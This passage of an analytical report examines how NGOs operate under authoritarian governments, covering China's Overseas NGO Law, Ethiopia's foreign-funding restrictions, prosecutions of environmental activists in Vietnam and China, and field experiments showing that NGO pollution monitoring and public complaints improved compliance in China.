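Capacity does not explain every case either. Wu describes a small group for gay and transgender people that changed its name and then its activities several times but still had to close, which suggests that some subjects are risky in themselves. By contrast, *State–society relations under a new model of control in China* (2020) examines three cases in which grassroots advocates took part in making policy, although the older theory predicts tighter control of such groups. It attributes their success partly to divisions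 within the state and partly to officials' habit of reacting to events. The least controlled grade in the table has also changed most since 2008, because the recent campaigns targeted the kind of informal group that officials used to leave alone.

### The Overseas NGO Law

Before 2017, most foreign NGOs in China had no clear legal status. The German Marshall Fund's *Hope Is With the People* estimates that there were between 1,000 and 6,000 of them in the 2010s. The Overseas NGO Law, which came into force on 1 January 2017, gave these groups two lawful ways to work on the mainland.

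A foreign NGO can open a representative office in China if it has a Chinese supervisory unit and registers with the police, instead of the civil affairs authorities. Without an office, it can find a Chinese partner and file a temporary activity lasting up to a year. A group that does neither may not operate in the country, as *Enforcing Boundaries* explains. The law also forbids foreign NGOs to conduct or fund political activities, but doesn't define them. Police may question staff, inspect offices, read documents and seal premises, Gan writes in *Why foreign NGOs are struggling with new Chinese law*.

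The Chinese partner faces this scrutiny too. It may take a foreign group's money only through a registered office or an approved temporary activity, and the authorities can penalise it for taking money any other way. *China's Overseas NGO Law and the Future of International Civil Society* reports that some Chinese organisations reduced or ended foreign partnerships before the law took effect because they feared that years of informal cooperation would incriminate them.

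Registrations began slowly. Gan reported in 2017 that only about 1 per cent of the foreign NGOs thought to be in China had registered. GIGA, a German research institute, found that after two years 734 organisations had either opened an office or carried out a temporary activity, and that the lack of a willing Chinese sponsor was still the main obstacle. Foreign groups had registered 779 offices and filed more than 6,600 temporary activities by January 2025, according to Sinica Podcast's *Mark Sidel on China's Oversight* (2025).

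The latest figures do not show that foreign NGOs are still leaving China. Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the Evolving Foreign NGO Regulatory Landscape in China* (2026) counts 728 existing offices in March 2026. The earlier total of 779 may include offices that had since closed, so the number has not necessarily fallen. Foreign groups opened 62 offices in 2025, the most in five years, 15 of them in Shanghai, where two districts now offer faster procedures. Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises foreign clients, describes this as a shift from policing to service.

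These totals are a poor guide to which agendas survived. ChinaFile found in 2021 that about half of all temporary activities had some connection with education, and that groups from Hong Kong had started about half of them. The Sinica interview describes foreign NGOs that turned their Chinese operations into local organisations, moved to neighbouring countries, became social enterprises or quietly left, and a count of offices would miss many of those changes.

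The effect on funding is also hard to measure. GIGA interprets the Overseas NGO Law and the 2016 Charity Law as a joint effort to replace foreign money with Chinese donations. If so, the effort has gone badly, since Wu notes that total donations in China were lower in 2024 than in 2016. *Are Donors Really Responding?* (2023), which covers all countries that received aid between 1981 and 2012, found that donors generally scaled back after governments passed laws against NGOs. Its data end before China's law, but the finding is consistent with what Wu heard in Guangdong.

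Devex's *China's foreign NGO law could weigh on the grassroots* reports that lawmakers exempted foreign colleges, hospitals and certain research institutes from the Overseas NGO Law's definition of a foreign NGO. A foreign university may therefore be able to run a joint AI project with a Chinese laboratory under ordinary academic rules, while a foreign charity that wanted to fund the same experiments would have to go through the police.

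According to ICNL's 2024 report, police in some places have applied China's foreign NGO law to foreign groups that support Chinese NGOs' activities outside China. It is unclear how common this interpretation is. Where police read the law this way, a foreign charity that paid for a Chinese NGO's staff to attend a workshop in Singapore might have to register in China or file the trip there.

### Ethiopia's rule on foreign money

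Chinese officials have so much discretion that it is hard to tell how much a group's treatment depends on its cause rather than its size, patron or luck. Ethiopia's Charities and Societies Proclamation of 2009 is a clearer test, because parliament specified in the law which causes to restrict.

Ethiopia's government had distrusted foreign-funded groups since the disputed election of 2005, when such groups trained voters and reported on abuses. A ruling-party document from 2006 described NGOs as vehicles for personal gain that served foreign agencies. The 2009 law divided organisations into three classes. "Ethiopian" charities could use foreign sources for no more than 10 per cent of their funds. "Ethiopian resident" charities had local members but took more than 10 per cent of their money from abroad, and "foreign" charities came from other countries. Only "Ethiopian" charities could work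 on subjects such as human rights, democracy and equality. ICNL points out that the limit applied to the money a group used, not the money it received.

So a clinic with foreign money could treat a woman whose husband had beaten her, but it could not campaign for her legal rights. In a poor country with few private donors, most rights groups depended on foreign grants, so the funding limit was close to a ban.

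To study what happened next, Dupuy, Ron and Prakash (2015, *Who Survived?*) interviewed NGO staff, donors and other experts in Addis Ababa in August 2011. They also used records from the new state agency that registered charities. They chose interviewees by asking well-informed people which organisations mattered. This method suits a small community where people know one another, but the sample was not random and probably favoured prominent groups in the capital.

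Most local human rights groups had disappeared, as had most "briefcase" NGOs, which existed mainly on paper. Of the rights-focused groups whose later status the researchers traced, only seven still worked specifically on human rights. According to INCLUDE, a platform for research on African development, some others survived by rebranding their human rights work as "development" or "service provision". Others went further and changed the work itself, moving to services for the poor, research or training for other NGOs. Foreign organisations, and local ones that already worked on several issues, found this easier than groups devoted to a single right.

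*Restrictions and Reforms*, a student thesis (Shanahan 2023), quotes the study's counts. Between 2009 and 2011, the number of registered local NGOs fell by a quarter, from 2,275 to 1,701, while foreign ones fell only from 266 to 262. INCLUDE gives a 45 per cent fall for the sector, which does not match these counts and may be based on a different list.

Whichever figure is right, it is a poor measure of how far the law suppressed rights work. Every organisation had to register again, so the records would have shrunk even if only inactive groups had dropped out. Even *Stifling human rights work*, an Amnesty International report that condemns the law, accepts that the sector needed better regulation. How active groups changed is stronger evidence. Those that adapted moved away from the restricted subjects, and foreign charities, which mostly provided aid, stayed. The study cannot establish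 how much rights work continued under a new name.

The government was evidently prepared to accept foreign money for rights work if it had a say in who received it. It could exempt particular organisations by signing agreements that let them use foreign money for this work. Two of the few beneficiaries were a pro-government group working in prisons and an HIV coalition chaired by Azeb Mesfin, the prime minister's wife. The government also treated money from a European Union fund as local because it helped to run the fund. By contrast, the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, closed its Ethiopian office after the draft agreement it received in April 2012 left no room for independent political work.

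Some of the groups that the law harmed asked allies abroad for help, with limited success. The groups had weak support among Ethiopians, and many donor governments kept giving Ethiopia aid because they valued it as a stable ally and approved of its record on development. Dupuy and colleagues conclude that dependence on foreign money makes NGOs politically vulnerable, since they claim to speak for citizens who do not fund them. An AI safety group in an authoritarian country would face the same difficulty if nearly all its money came from foreign philanthropists.

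In 2019, under a new prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, Ethiopia replaced the law and restored rights groups' access to foreign funding. ICNL's *Seven Years On* finds, from 11 case studies, that organisations could resume work they had stopped. The restrictions are now narrower, but foreign organisations still may not lobby political parties, educate voters or observe elections.

The improvement has been fragile. Starting in late 2024, the authorities suspended five prominent rights groups on grounds that Human Rights Watch called vague and political in *Ethiopia* (2025). They later lifted the suspensions, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Ethiopia* (2026). International IDEA's *Proposed legal changes threaten civil society* (2025) describes a draft amendment that would again ban foreign funding, this time for work on governance or elections. ICNL reports signs in October 2025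 that officials had softened the draft after NGOs objected, but it still listed the draft as pending in August 2026.

### When technical work leads to prison

Rules on registration and funding stop most unwelcome work without anyone going to prison. Prosecutors can still pursue people whose organisations survive those rules, including people who work mainly with data.

In October 2016 state security officers in the Chinese city of Changsha detained Liu Shu for ten days. She headed Shuguang Environmental, a local group that had tested for heavy metals in Hunan province and publicised the results. The officers accused her of revealing state secrets related to counter-espionage work, an offence that allowed them to hold her for up to fifteen days without trial. Her supporters attributed the detention to the group's pollution data.

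Chinese officials had treated soil data as secret before, though soil samples have no obvious connection with espionage. In 2013 the environment ministry refused to release a national soil survey, saying the data were secret. No court heard the case against Liu, so outsiders could not compare the accusation with the evidence. Other groups that tested soil had to guess which of her activities had caused the trouble, as in the cautionary stories that Stern and Hassid collected from lawyers and journalists.

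Vietnamese courts have imposed much longer sentences on environmentalists. Nguy Thi Khanh founded the Green Innovation and Development Centre (GreenID), which studied the costs of coal power and worked with state agencies on energy planning. In 2018 she won the Goldman Environmental Prize, worth US$200,000. Police arrested her in January 2022, and in June a Hanoi court sentenced her to two years in prison for evading tax on the prize. The disputed tax was about a tenth of the prize money. An appeal court reduced the sentence to 21 months, and the authorities released her in May 2023, five months early.

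Dang Dinh Bach, a lawyer, ran a centre that advised communities harmed by pollution and development projects. He also belonged to a network of NGOs that wanted to monitor Vietnam's trade agreement with the European Union, which promised civil society an advisory role. Police arrested him in June 2021. The following January a court sentenced him to five years for evading more than 1.3 billion dong (over US$55,000) in tax on foreign grants, and he lost his appeal.

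The Vietnamese government said these were ordinary tax offences unrelated to environmental work. Critics, including the human rights group the 88 Project, replied that the tax rules for foreign grants were unclear and that the courts had punished the defendants more harshly than other people who owed tax. In 2023 a United Nations panel on arbitrary detention found that Vietnam had no lawful basis for holding Bach.

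Both accounts could be partly true, because a person may owe tax and still go to prison for political reasons. The pattern of cases supports the critics. By the end of September 2023, courts had convicted five NGO leaders of tax evasion, including three well-known environmentalists. Unclear tax rules make selective prosecution easy, since almost any group with foreign grants may have made a mistake.

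It is less clear what the authorities objected to. Bach had connected NGOs with one another and with a foreign government body, which fits the authorities' familiar fear of independent organising. Khanh seemed much safer because she offered officials technical advice and usually avoided confrontation, as scholars of consultative authoritarianism would recommend. But she had also built an alliance of NGOs, and her advice threatened the coal industry, so her case does not show whether technical advice alone would have led to prison.

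Ngo Thi To Nhien directed the Vietnam Initiative for Energy Transition, a think tank, and had advised international development agencies. Police arrested her in September 2023 and accused her of appropriating the documents of a state body. They said she had obtained internal papers connected with the state electricity company. In June 2024 a court tried her behind closed doors and sentenced her to three and a half years in prison.

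Her defenders argued that the police had turned ordinary energy research into a crime. She may have held papers she had no right to, but because the trial was closed, outsiders could not judge whether they were sensitive. An analyst can hardly plan a power grid without the electricity company's data. Someone testing an unreleased AI model, or checking a police database for errors, would also need inside information.

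### How the energy donors responded

Nhien's arrest was awkward for several foreign governments because, according to the 88 Project, she had been working on a programme they were paying for. In December 2022, when Khanh and Bach were already in prison, Vietnam had agreed a Just Energy Transition Partnership with the G7 countries, the European Union, Norway and Denmark. The partners promised to mobilise US$15.5 billion over three to five years, half public and half private, to help the country move away from coal. The agreement also called for regular consultation with NGOs and the media.

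Human rights and environmental groups urged the donors to withhold the money until Vietnam freed the imprisoned campaigners. American and European officials expressed concern about the arrests, but the partners did not suspend the programme. At the UN climate summit in Dubai on 1 December 2023, eleven weeks after Nhien's arrest, Vietnam, with the donors' support, presented its plan for using the money. The United States left the partnership in March 2025, when the Trump administration also withdrew from similar agreements with other countries.

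The donors had a serious reason to continue, because Vietnam burns a great deal of coal and a suspension would have delayed cleaner power with no guarantee that the prisoners would be freed. Private diplomacy may also have helped secure Khanh's early release, but any success was limited, because police arrested another prominent environmentalist, Hoang Thi Minh Hong, later the same month.

Donors have sometimes been tougher. In 2011 the Global Fund, which finances HIV programmes, froze its grants to China in a dispute partly about independent groups. The energy partners' US$15.5 billion gave them less leverage than it might seem, because most of it was to come as loans and private investment, on terms that Vietnamese officials already considered too expensive. A threat to withdraw the money might not have worried those officials much.

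## How environmental groups persuade officials

State security officers detained Liu Shu in Changsha in 2016. That same year, water officials in the southern Chinese city of Guangzhou were inviting a small environmental group to meetings every month or two. The group listed its complaints, and the director assigned them to his staff, who took careful notes. The group's leader was unsure whether anyone then solved the problems.

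For *Advocacy in an Authoritarian State*, Dai and Spires (2017) interviewed the leaders of this group and seven others in Guangzhou and Shenzhen that year. The groups each had three to ten full-time staff, and five had no formal link to the government. All eight had legal status, which was easier to get in Guangdong because the province had let NGOs register without a supervisory unit since 2012. Guangdong was also known for its relatively open politics, so groups in stricter provinces may have achieved less.

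### From the mayor's mailbox to the newspapers

The groups usually began with official procedures, such as information requests, letters and proposals to the city legislature. Officials can hardly call these procedures illegitimate, but they can delay responding. One group waited months for a two-hour first meeting with the environment bureau. After several departments had referred another group's problem to one another, the group wrote to the mayor through a public online mailbox, and the mayor ordered a solution.

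Regular contact with officials makes later requests easier. One group's leader said that officials would normally spend a long time verifying a report about a polluting factory, but could act quickly if they trusted the group's evidence. By this leader's count, officials used to handle thirty cases a month and could now handle sixty.

When officials ignored them, some groups went to the press. One group phoned an official to say that subway builders were dumping red mud into a river, and an investigator told it not to call about "such a trifle". The group posted the information online and newspapers took up the story. The authorities then penalised the construction company and tightened river protection. Another group wanted to stop a developer backed by the local government from building roads through a nature reserve. Local journalists were under pressure not to cover the story, so the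 group brought in journalists from Beijing, and the company soon promised to stop.

None of the eight groups organised street protests.

### The Liuxi River

A campaign over the Liuxi River in Guangzhou combined these methods and lasted almost two years. In January 2015 the city's water bureau proposed ending the protected status of the river's lower course. It argued that the water had long fallen short of drinking standards and that the city no longer relied on it. The bureau gave the public seven days to comment, and five environmental groups submitted the opinions of 500 residents and their own letters. They also got articles into newspapers and publicly asked whether the bureau wanted to make way for several industrial projects planned for the protected area.

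The bureau invited some of the groups to a tense meeting at which neither side gave way. The groups then found allies in the city's political advisory body and sought attention at the annual session of the local legislature. Officials promised in the newspapers to clean the river even if it lost its status, and in March 2016 the city announced a cleanup plan. In June, a month before a public hearing, the environment bureau announced that the protected zone would remain but become much smaller. The groups sent the mayor messages from thousands of people and kept demanding the original boundary. In October the provincial government approved the smaller zone but made the rest of the original area a "quasi-protection" zone, where polluting industrial projects were still illegal.

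The groups failed to preserve the boundary but kept out the factories they had feared. Nobody outside the government knows how much the campaign contributed to this compromise, because Chinese officials seldom explain such decisions. The campaign probably had some influence, since the original plan would have removed the protection altogether and officials made concessions after sustained public criticism.

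### The same demand as a right and as an offer of help

The groups took care over framing, which means choosing the terms in which to present a demand. Suppose, to take an invented example, that a group wants an environment bureau to publish its tests of a river. It could claim this as a right:

> Residents have a right to know what is in their water. The bureau has kept its results secret for three years. It must publish them and explain why it let factories pollute the river.

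Or it could offer to help the state carry out its own policy:

> The central government has called for cleaner rivers and more public participation. If the bureau publishes its results, our volunteers can test the water between inspections and help find the source of the pollution.

When an environmental group offers help, an official can accept it without admitting a mistake and can report it to superiors as progress on their own policy. One Guangzhou group told nervous water officials that it had come "not to find out who is responsible for what" but to make their work go more smoothly. A green transport group invited the mayor to cycle with its members because he already favoured bicycles as a way to reduce traffic jams.

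Authoritarian officials may be especially receptive to practical help. *Lobbying the Autocrat* (2021), an issue of the political science newsletter *Democracy and Autocracy*, summarises Marcel Hanegraaff and Iskander De Bruycker's survey of negotiators at seven diplomatic conferences. Negotiators from authoritarian countries wanted technical expertise from interest groups about as much as those from democracies did, but they were less likely to ask how much support a policy had. The survey covered diplomats rather than city water officials, but the Guangdong groups had learned to offer similar expertise.

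The offer of help leaves out the three years of secrecy and the officials who let the pollution continue. It also weakens the demand, because a bureau can decline an offer from volunteers, and the group loses its argument if Beijing's priorities change. Residents with a right to the results could still insist on them. If the bureau's staff are taking bribes from the factories, a group that has promised not to look for culprits cannot easily mention it. A researcher who offered to test a ministry's AI system for errors would also find it hard to ask whom the system had already harmed.

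Groups can still claim rights that the central government has written into law. Lawsuits over these rights were rare, but one of the eight groups sued a district bureau for failing to publish environmental data, refused a private settlement and won. Its leader said the aim was to make law "the most important criterion of national governance", which sounds much like official policy.

### Four ways to influence a draft law

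A group that wants to change a national law cannot point to a single polluter and has to compete with others for lawmakers' attention. *Listening and Learning* (Teets, 2024) compares four channels that Chinese groups use while the government is drafting a law. It sorts them by their effect on policy and their inclusiveness, meaning how much people outside government can discuss the policy with one another.

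| | More inclusive | Less inclusive |
|---|---|---|
| More effective | Conference reports | Consultations |
| Less effective | Media publicity | Public comments |

Anyone may submit a public comment, but Teets counts this channel as exclusive because each person writes alone and only officials read the comments. In a consultation, officials choose whom to invite. For a conference report, organisers hold a meeting of NGOs, academics, lawyers and often officials, then combine their views in one document for the government.

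Teets found no sign that media publicity swayed national lawmakers, although it worked well against the subway builders in Guangzhou. Local officials probably have more to fear from the press, because their superiors read it.

Teets's ranking relies heavily on interviews at five NGOs and research institutes in Beijing and Shanghai in late 2023. She acknowledges that she could not measure the effect of private consultations, so their high rank depends on the impressions of people who took part or wanted to. The evidence for conference reports is more direct. The China Foundation Development Forum, a well-connected group, found two articles in a draft law that repeated its own report almost word for word.

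China revised its Charity Law between December 2022 and December 2023. Teets used software to count how often topics appeared in successive drafts and in the reports of experts who met to discuss the drafts. In a first round of about ten meetings, the experts focused on easier public fundraising, tax relief for donations, and a new type of organisation, the charitable trust. The next draft gave space to fundraising and trusts but little to tax.

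The government was also concerned with which level of the civil affairs bureaucracy should supervise charities. The experts had seldom mentioned this, but it took up more of the following draft. At their next meetings, the experts discussed it too, along with online fundraising platforms, which also interested officials. They kept pressing for easier fundraising but dropped trusts and tax, which had dominated their earlier meetings. The final law reduced the wait for a fundraising certificate from two years to one and kept the government's emphasis on supervision.

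The experts therefore got some of what they wanted on fundraising, while their agenda moved towards the government's. Word counts don't show why. The experts may have given up on tax because officials weren't listening, or stopped discussing trusts because an earlier draft had already dealt with them. A representative of the foundation forum thought the government set the limits from the start. He told Teets that neither a famous name nor a large number of comments could save a proposal that was "too advanced for the times".

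### Which groups take part

Most environmental groups are less well connected than the foundation forum. In *Nonprofit Policy Advocacy under Authoritarianism*, Tang, Lo and Li (2017) surveyed 267 environmental NGOs across China and held 30 interviews to find out which groups attempt advocacy. They looked at how much each group invested in advocacy and whether it used insider tactics, such as contacting officials, or outsider tactics, such as educating the public. Government funding, affiliation with a government body, foundation grants and cooperation with other NGOs all influenced what groups did.

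In Dai and Spires' summary of the survey, groups with government funding were more likely to engage in advocacy, while grassroots groups lacked capacity and worried about getting into trouble. The funding probably brought useful contact with officials, though officials may also have chosen to fund groups whose advice they already valued.

Li later found that independent environmental groups had little access to policymaking and tried mainly to raise public awareness, according to Democracy and Autocracy. Groups with close links to the state had more access. *The power of policy networks in authoritarian regimes* (Teets 2018) describes groups that used their supervisory unit, a compulsory sponsor, to reach policymakers they could not otherwise have met.

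*Participation without Contestation* (Su, Ma and Zhang 2022) surveyed registered NGOs in three provinces and found that the more autonomous ones negotiated with the government more actively. This need not contradict the survey of 267 groups. An NGO can take official money and still run its own affairs, and one that negotiates often may seldom get what it wants. *State Power and Nongovernmental Organizations' Policy Advocacy in China* (Su and Zhang 2021), also based on a survey in three provinces, found that NGOs preferred political advocacy to social advocacy but did little of either.

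### The Nu River dams

The campaign against dams on the Nu River illustrates Mertha's point that disagreements inside the state help advocates. In 2003 Yunnan's provincial government announced plans for 13 dams on the river, some inside a world heritage site. The dams would have displaced about 50,000 people. The province, the power company Huadian and the national planning and water authorities supported the project. The State Environmental Protection Administration (SEPA), a relatively weak national agency, opposed it. An environmental assessment law that took effect that September gave SEPA grounds to object.

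*NGOs and the Search for Chinese Civil Society* (Büsgen, 2006) reconstructs the campaign from interviews in 2005. Wang Yongchen, a journalist who led an environmental group, was a close friend of Mu Guangfeng, the SEPA official in charge of environmental assessments. She used this connection to help He Daming, a Yunnan scientist critical of the project, join an expert meeting at the agency, where he reportedly played a key part in its decision to reject the project's assessment. The campaigners also gave SEPA the public support it needed against its more powerful opponents. Wang collected 62 signatures from well-known scientists, artists, journalists and NGO leaders, and her group helped take reporters to the remote valley. The campaigners justified their criticism of the province by citing the central government's own policies on sustainable development.

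In April 2004 Premier Wen Jiabao suspended the project, citing public concern and the objections of "the environmental protection side".

The campaigners disagreed about how much they had contributed. One NGO director called the groups' apparent strength an illusion and said SEPA had used them for its own purposes. Büsgen had worked for a German funder in China, knew some of the campaigners as friends and relied mostly on accounts from their side. But an official at the water ministry, which supported the dams, told him that NGO criticism and media attention had led to further assessment and brought social scientists into the planning.

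The suspension did not end the project. SEPA approved a revised assessment in August 2005. Wen later stopped work again, this time on a dam at Liuku (Dialogue Earth, *Wen again delays Nu River dam work*). The government officially revived the project shortly before he left office in March 2013 (Taipei Times, 2013). By then, the campaign and its allies had held up the dams, on and off, for almost nine years.

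Some campaigners suffered for it, especially in Yunnan. Green Watershed, based in the provincial capital, had taken villagers from the Nu to meet people displaced by an earlier dam, and had brought villagers to a United Nations conference where they criticised how officials made decisions about dams. Police investigated the group, seized its computers and confiscated the passport of its founder, Yu Xiaogang, and the province did not renew the group's registration. McDonald, the US director of the China Rivers Project, writes in a review of Mertha's book on Chinese dam campaigns that local officials also bullied other opponents and withheld information from villagers. The Beijing groups were outside the province's jurisdiction and mostly came under less pressure. An ally in a national agency thus protected people who lobbied in Beijing better than people who organised villagers.

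### Wider participation or loyal experts

Dai and Spires believe that such advocacy can widen political participation. The Guangdong groups taught residents to test water, request official information and write to the environment bureau. Four of the eight groups kept advocating when officials pressed them to stop. Once the state opens a channel, it cannot fully control what people do with it, so Dai and Spires think consultative authoritarianism describes the state's ideal better than its actual dealings with these groups. They accept that the same work can make the government more competent and help it stay in power.

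Some of the evidence is less encouraging. Several groups found involving the public much harder than they had expected, and one said it was harder than sending proposals to the government. Another had grown out of a neighbourhood protest against a waste incinerator, but by 2016 had close ties only with activists and scholars. A third had become content to report polluters and make suggestions through official bodies, and no longer tried to involve ordinary citizens.

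Teets argues that the government under Xi now prefers consultations and public comments, which keep citizens apart, and that this leaves room mostly for "loyal experts". A research institute employee told her that officials listen most to academics, who have high status and often went to the same universities as the officials. China's best-known AI policy entrepreneurs have similar advantages. *Lobbying the Autocrat* (Grömping and Teets 2023), which covers several countries, finds that authoritarian governments give groups fewer ways to reach officials, want less of their information and control them more tightly than democracies do. In an earlier essay, Grömping and Teets warned that lobbying may improve policy without representing more people, because the new voices may only mirror divisions within the elite. That could describe the Nu River campaign, in which the NGOs had the most influence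 while SEPA was fighting Yunnan.

However, selecting loyal experts does not necessarily strengthen the regime. Teets thinks people's views change when they discuss a policy together, and that officials who consult them one at a time miss what those people would have learned from one another. She expects this to leave the government with worse advice and more fragile legitimacy.

The evidence that the state favours well-connected experts is stronger than the evidence of wider participation, because it appears in both the survey of environmental groups and the Charity Law interviews. Dai and Spires's more hopeful argument depends on whether residents who learn to test a river or request data later use those skills in disputes where officials have not invited their help. Dai and Spires interviewed the groups' leaders but did not follow the residents.

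## What independent pollution monitoring achieved in China

The people who campaigned for the Nu and Liuxi rivers could not find out what officials would have decided without them. For one kind of advocacy, pollution monitoring, researchers have been able to estimate what would have happened without it. Mark Buntaine of the University of California, Santa Barbara, Bing Zhang of Nanjing University and colleagues ran three experiments with Chinese NGOs between 2015 and 2020, choosing at random which cities, rivers or factories the NGOs would report on. Random choice makes those the NGOs reported on and those they didn't alike on average, so a clear difference that appears later is probably an effect of the reports.

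### How to score a city

Ma Jun, the activist who credits early air quality data with making officials more open, was an investigative reporter before he founded the Institute of Public and Environmental Affairs, which is not part of any state agency. In 2008 the institute began to publish the Pollution Information Transparency Index, an annual rating of city governments. The index measures how well each city obeys central government rules that took effect that May and require local governments to publish factories' violations, emissions data, environmental impact assessments and the outcome of citizens' complaints. A heavily polluted city can therefore outscore a cleaner one by disclosing more.

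Anderson, Buntaine and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Governmental Monitoring of Local Governments Increases Compliance with Central Mandates*, describe how the institute divides the 100 points.

| What the city discloses | Points |
|---|---|
| Factories' violations, environmental grades and pollution fees, and readings from automatic monitors | 50 |
| Major companies' emissions and clean production audits | 20 |
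| Its handling of complaints and requests for information | 15 |
| Environmental impact assessments | 15 |

A city that does exactly what the law requires earns 60 points out of 100. The other 40 are for information that is prompt, well organised and easy to understand, because a city can comply with the law and still make its data almost impossible to use.

A city can earn up to 23 points for publishing records of factories' violations. If the raters expect a city of its size and industry to have 900 violations on record and it publishes 850, it earns 6.3 points out of 7. Monthly updates earn 3.2 out of 4. Records that give the place and time of each violation, the rule broken and the concentration of the pollutant earn 4.8 out of 8, and a search engine and a separate web page earn 1.6 out of 4. The total is 15.9.

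Scoring one city took the researchers about a week of one person's work. A ministry official could easily check one item on one website, but checking everything in hundreds of cities would be a large job, and the institute does it for free. The environment ministry responded to the index by publicly welcoming social organisations' help in promoting disclosure. Most of the mentions of the index that the researchers found on government websites came from provincial governments, which supervise the cities.

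### Public ratings and secret ones

By 2014 the institute was rating 120 major cities, and local NGOs were using its method to rate 28 more. For the experiment, Anderson and colleagues picked 50 cities, mostly mid-sized, that nobody had rated before. They paired cities with similar 2014 scores and randomly chose one from each pair. The institute published the ratings of those 25 cities, and the researchers sent the report to their environment bureaus. The team rated the other 25 without telling those cities.

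| Average score | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities rated publicly | 39.9 | 48.8 | 53.4 |
| Cities rated secretly | 39.8 | 41.5 | 46.3 |

The secretly rated cities improved too, probably because Beijing was tightening the rules. Publishing the ratings added an estimated 7.3 points in the first year and 6.9 by the second. The first-year result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The second-year result is a little less certain, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6 per cent of the time. Even the publicly rated cities averaged less than 60.

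The researchers picked cities that they expected to respond well, so the effect elsewhere may be smaller. But secretly rated cities also improved when the institute rated another city in their province, which would make the measured gap too small. The score measures disclosure, so the experiment doesn't show whether air or water got cleaner.

The team explains the result with a model that resembles Lorentzen's account of why rulers let reporters expose local officials. A local government would rather ignore a costly rule if nobody checks. The central government would rather not pay for checks if everybody obeys. Each side has to keep the other guessing, and the model settles where the central government gains exactly as much from checking as it spends:

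probability that a local government disobeys = *c* ÷ (*e* × *d*)

Here *c* is the cost of checking, *d* is the harm that public discontent over disobedience does to the central government, and *e* is the share of that harm it can undo by enforcing the rule. With invented values of 2 for *c*, 10 for *d* and ½ for *e*, local governments disobey 40 per cent of the time. An NGO that halves the cost of checking reduces this to 20 per cent. An NGO that doubled the harm from public discontent would have the same effect, but the authorities would be unlikely to tolerate it for long. The model also assumes that the central government can punish officials by more than they gain from disobeying, which a weak state may be unable to do.

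The ratings may have worked by making it cheaper for higher officials to check on cities, which fits the evidence better than public anger does. Publishing the ratings did not generally increase discussion of pollution on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform similar to Twitter, and posts that mentioned "pollution" seem to have become less common in the publicly rated cities. Complaints to environment bureaus may have risen slightly. But there is little evidence that higher officials used the ratings. Only five of ten officials interviewed in publicly rated cities had heard of the index, although three had used the institute's report to improve their disclosure. A local scholar said that higher authorities had inspected cities' disclosure only once in two years because inspections were expensive.

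Buntaine concludes in *AJPS Author Summary* that NGOs can play this role as long as they do not increase public discontent. Interviews with seven local NGOs that had adopted the institute's method mostly support this conclusion. None had needed permission to rate its city. One NGO stopped during the annual political meetings at an environment bureau's request and resumed afterwards. A local government with a low score sued another NGO to make it stop, but the provincial environment bureau kept encouraging the NGO. However, the government cancelled one group's plan to send thousands of volunteers to test rural drinking water. The group said that drinking water was a more sensitive subject, while the researchers put more weight on the number of volunteers.

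### Reports for officials and posters for residents

The next experiment concerned clean water, which matters more to most people than disclosure. China's "black and smelly" rivers programme requires local governments to clean up badly polluted urban waterways. Higher authorities rarely inspect the small ones and rely on local governments' own accounts of progress. *Citizen monitoring of waterways decreases pollution in China by supporting government action* (Buntaine, Zhang and Hunnicutt, 2021) studied 160 such waterways in Jiangsu, a heavily industrial province. At the start, 91 per cent of them failed the official standard.

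The team chose 80 waterways at random for monitoring and left the other 80 alone. A local NGO, the Mochou Ecological and Environmental Protection Association, trained about three residents for each monitored waterway. Twice a month for 15 months they noted how the water looked and smelled, tested it with cheap chemical kits and sent in the results by phone. The researchers turned these into quarterly scores and rankings, which they distributed in different ways:

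- For 20 waterways, they sent reports to city, county and provincial authorities.
- For 20, volunteers put up eight to ten posters where residents would see them.
- For 40, they did both.

Professional laboratories measured the water before the monitoring began and twice at the end, so the result does not depend on the volunteers' kits.

Pollution was 19 per cent lower, on average, where officials had received reports than where they had not. The reports probably helped, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1 to 37 per cent, so the benefit could have been anything from trivial to very large. The researchers had to drop dissolved oxygen, one of the seven measures planned for their index, because the readings were unreliable. They still found an improvement when they calculated the index in other ways.

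Posters had no detectable effect on the water, on littering or on residents' willingness to complain. Hardly anyone seems to have read them. Over the whole study, people scanned the phone code on each waterway's posters an average of 9.3 times. About 11 per cent of residents near the posters said they learned about local water from community notices, compared with 12 per cent near waterways with no monitoring.

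The researchers could not observe what happened inside the government when a report arrived, but they reached officials responsible for 82 of the waterways. Forty per cent of these officials said their superiors pressed them to respond to citizens' complaints, so they may have treated the quarterly report as a complaint that their superiors had also seen.

### Complaints that other people can see

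The largest experiment covered 24,620 industrial plants, which produce more than three-quarters of China's industrial emissions. The environment ministry requires these plants to carry automatic monitors, and provincial websites publish the readings hourly. Regulators therefore know which plants break the limits, but a third of the plants still broke one at least once in 2019.

In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (2024), Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues divided the plants at random before the experiment began in May 2020. One-seventh formed the control group, and nobody on the team complained when these plants broke a pollution limit. When a plant in the next five-sevenths broke a limit, a volunteer complained privately by calling the official pollution hotline, using its website, sending the regulator a direct message on Weibo or phoning the company. For the remaining seventh,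 a volunteer posted much the same complaint publicly on Weibo and tagged the local environment bureau's official account. The volunteers had made 2,941 complaints by the end of December.

| Change compared with the control group | Private complaints | Public complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Daily chance of breaking a limit | About 24% lower | About 62% lower |
| Sulphur dioxide concentration | No clear change | 12.2% lower |
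| Chemical oxygen demand, a measure of water pollution | No clear change | 3.7% lower |

*Does Citizen Participation Affect Environmental Governance in China?*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre, calls the effect of private complaints marginal. That is fair for pollutant concentrations, but it understates the effect on violations, which fell by a quarter.

Almost all the improvement came from plants that had broken pollution limits in the weeks before the experiment. The researchers joined some inspections and found that large plants usually owned the equipment they needed but sometimes switched it off to save energy, so a regulator who insisted could get quick results. Control plants did not pollute more in places where volunteers were complaining about nearly all the other plants, so regulators do not seem to have simply shifted their attention from one plant to another.

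To test whether visibility mattered, the team paid a promotion company to add about ten "likes" and "shares" to half of the public posts. The unpromoted posts averaged fewer than one. Regulators replied to 15.5 per cent of the unpromoted posts and to about 6 percentage points more of the promoted ones. They wrote replies twice as long to the promoted posts and were nearly 65 per cent more likely to report an inspection. A local regulator cannot know which posts with a few likes will go on to attract thousands.

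### Why publicity helped with factories and not with rivers

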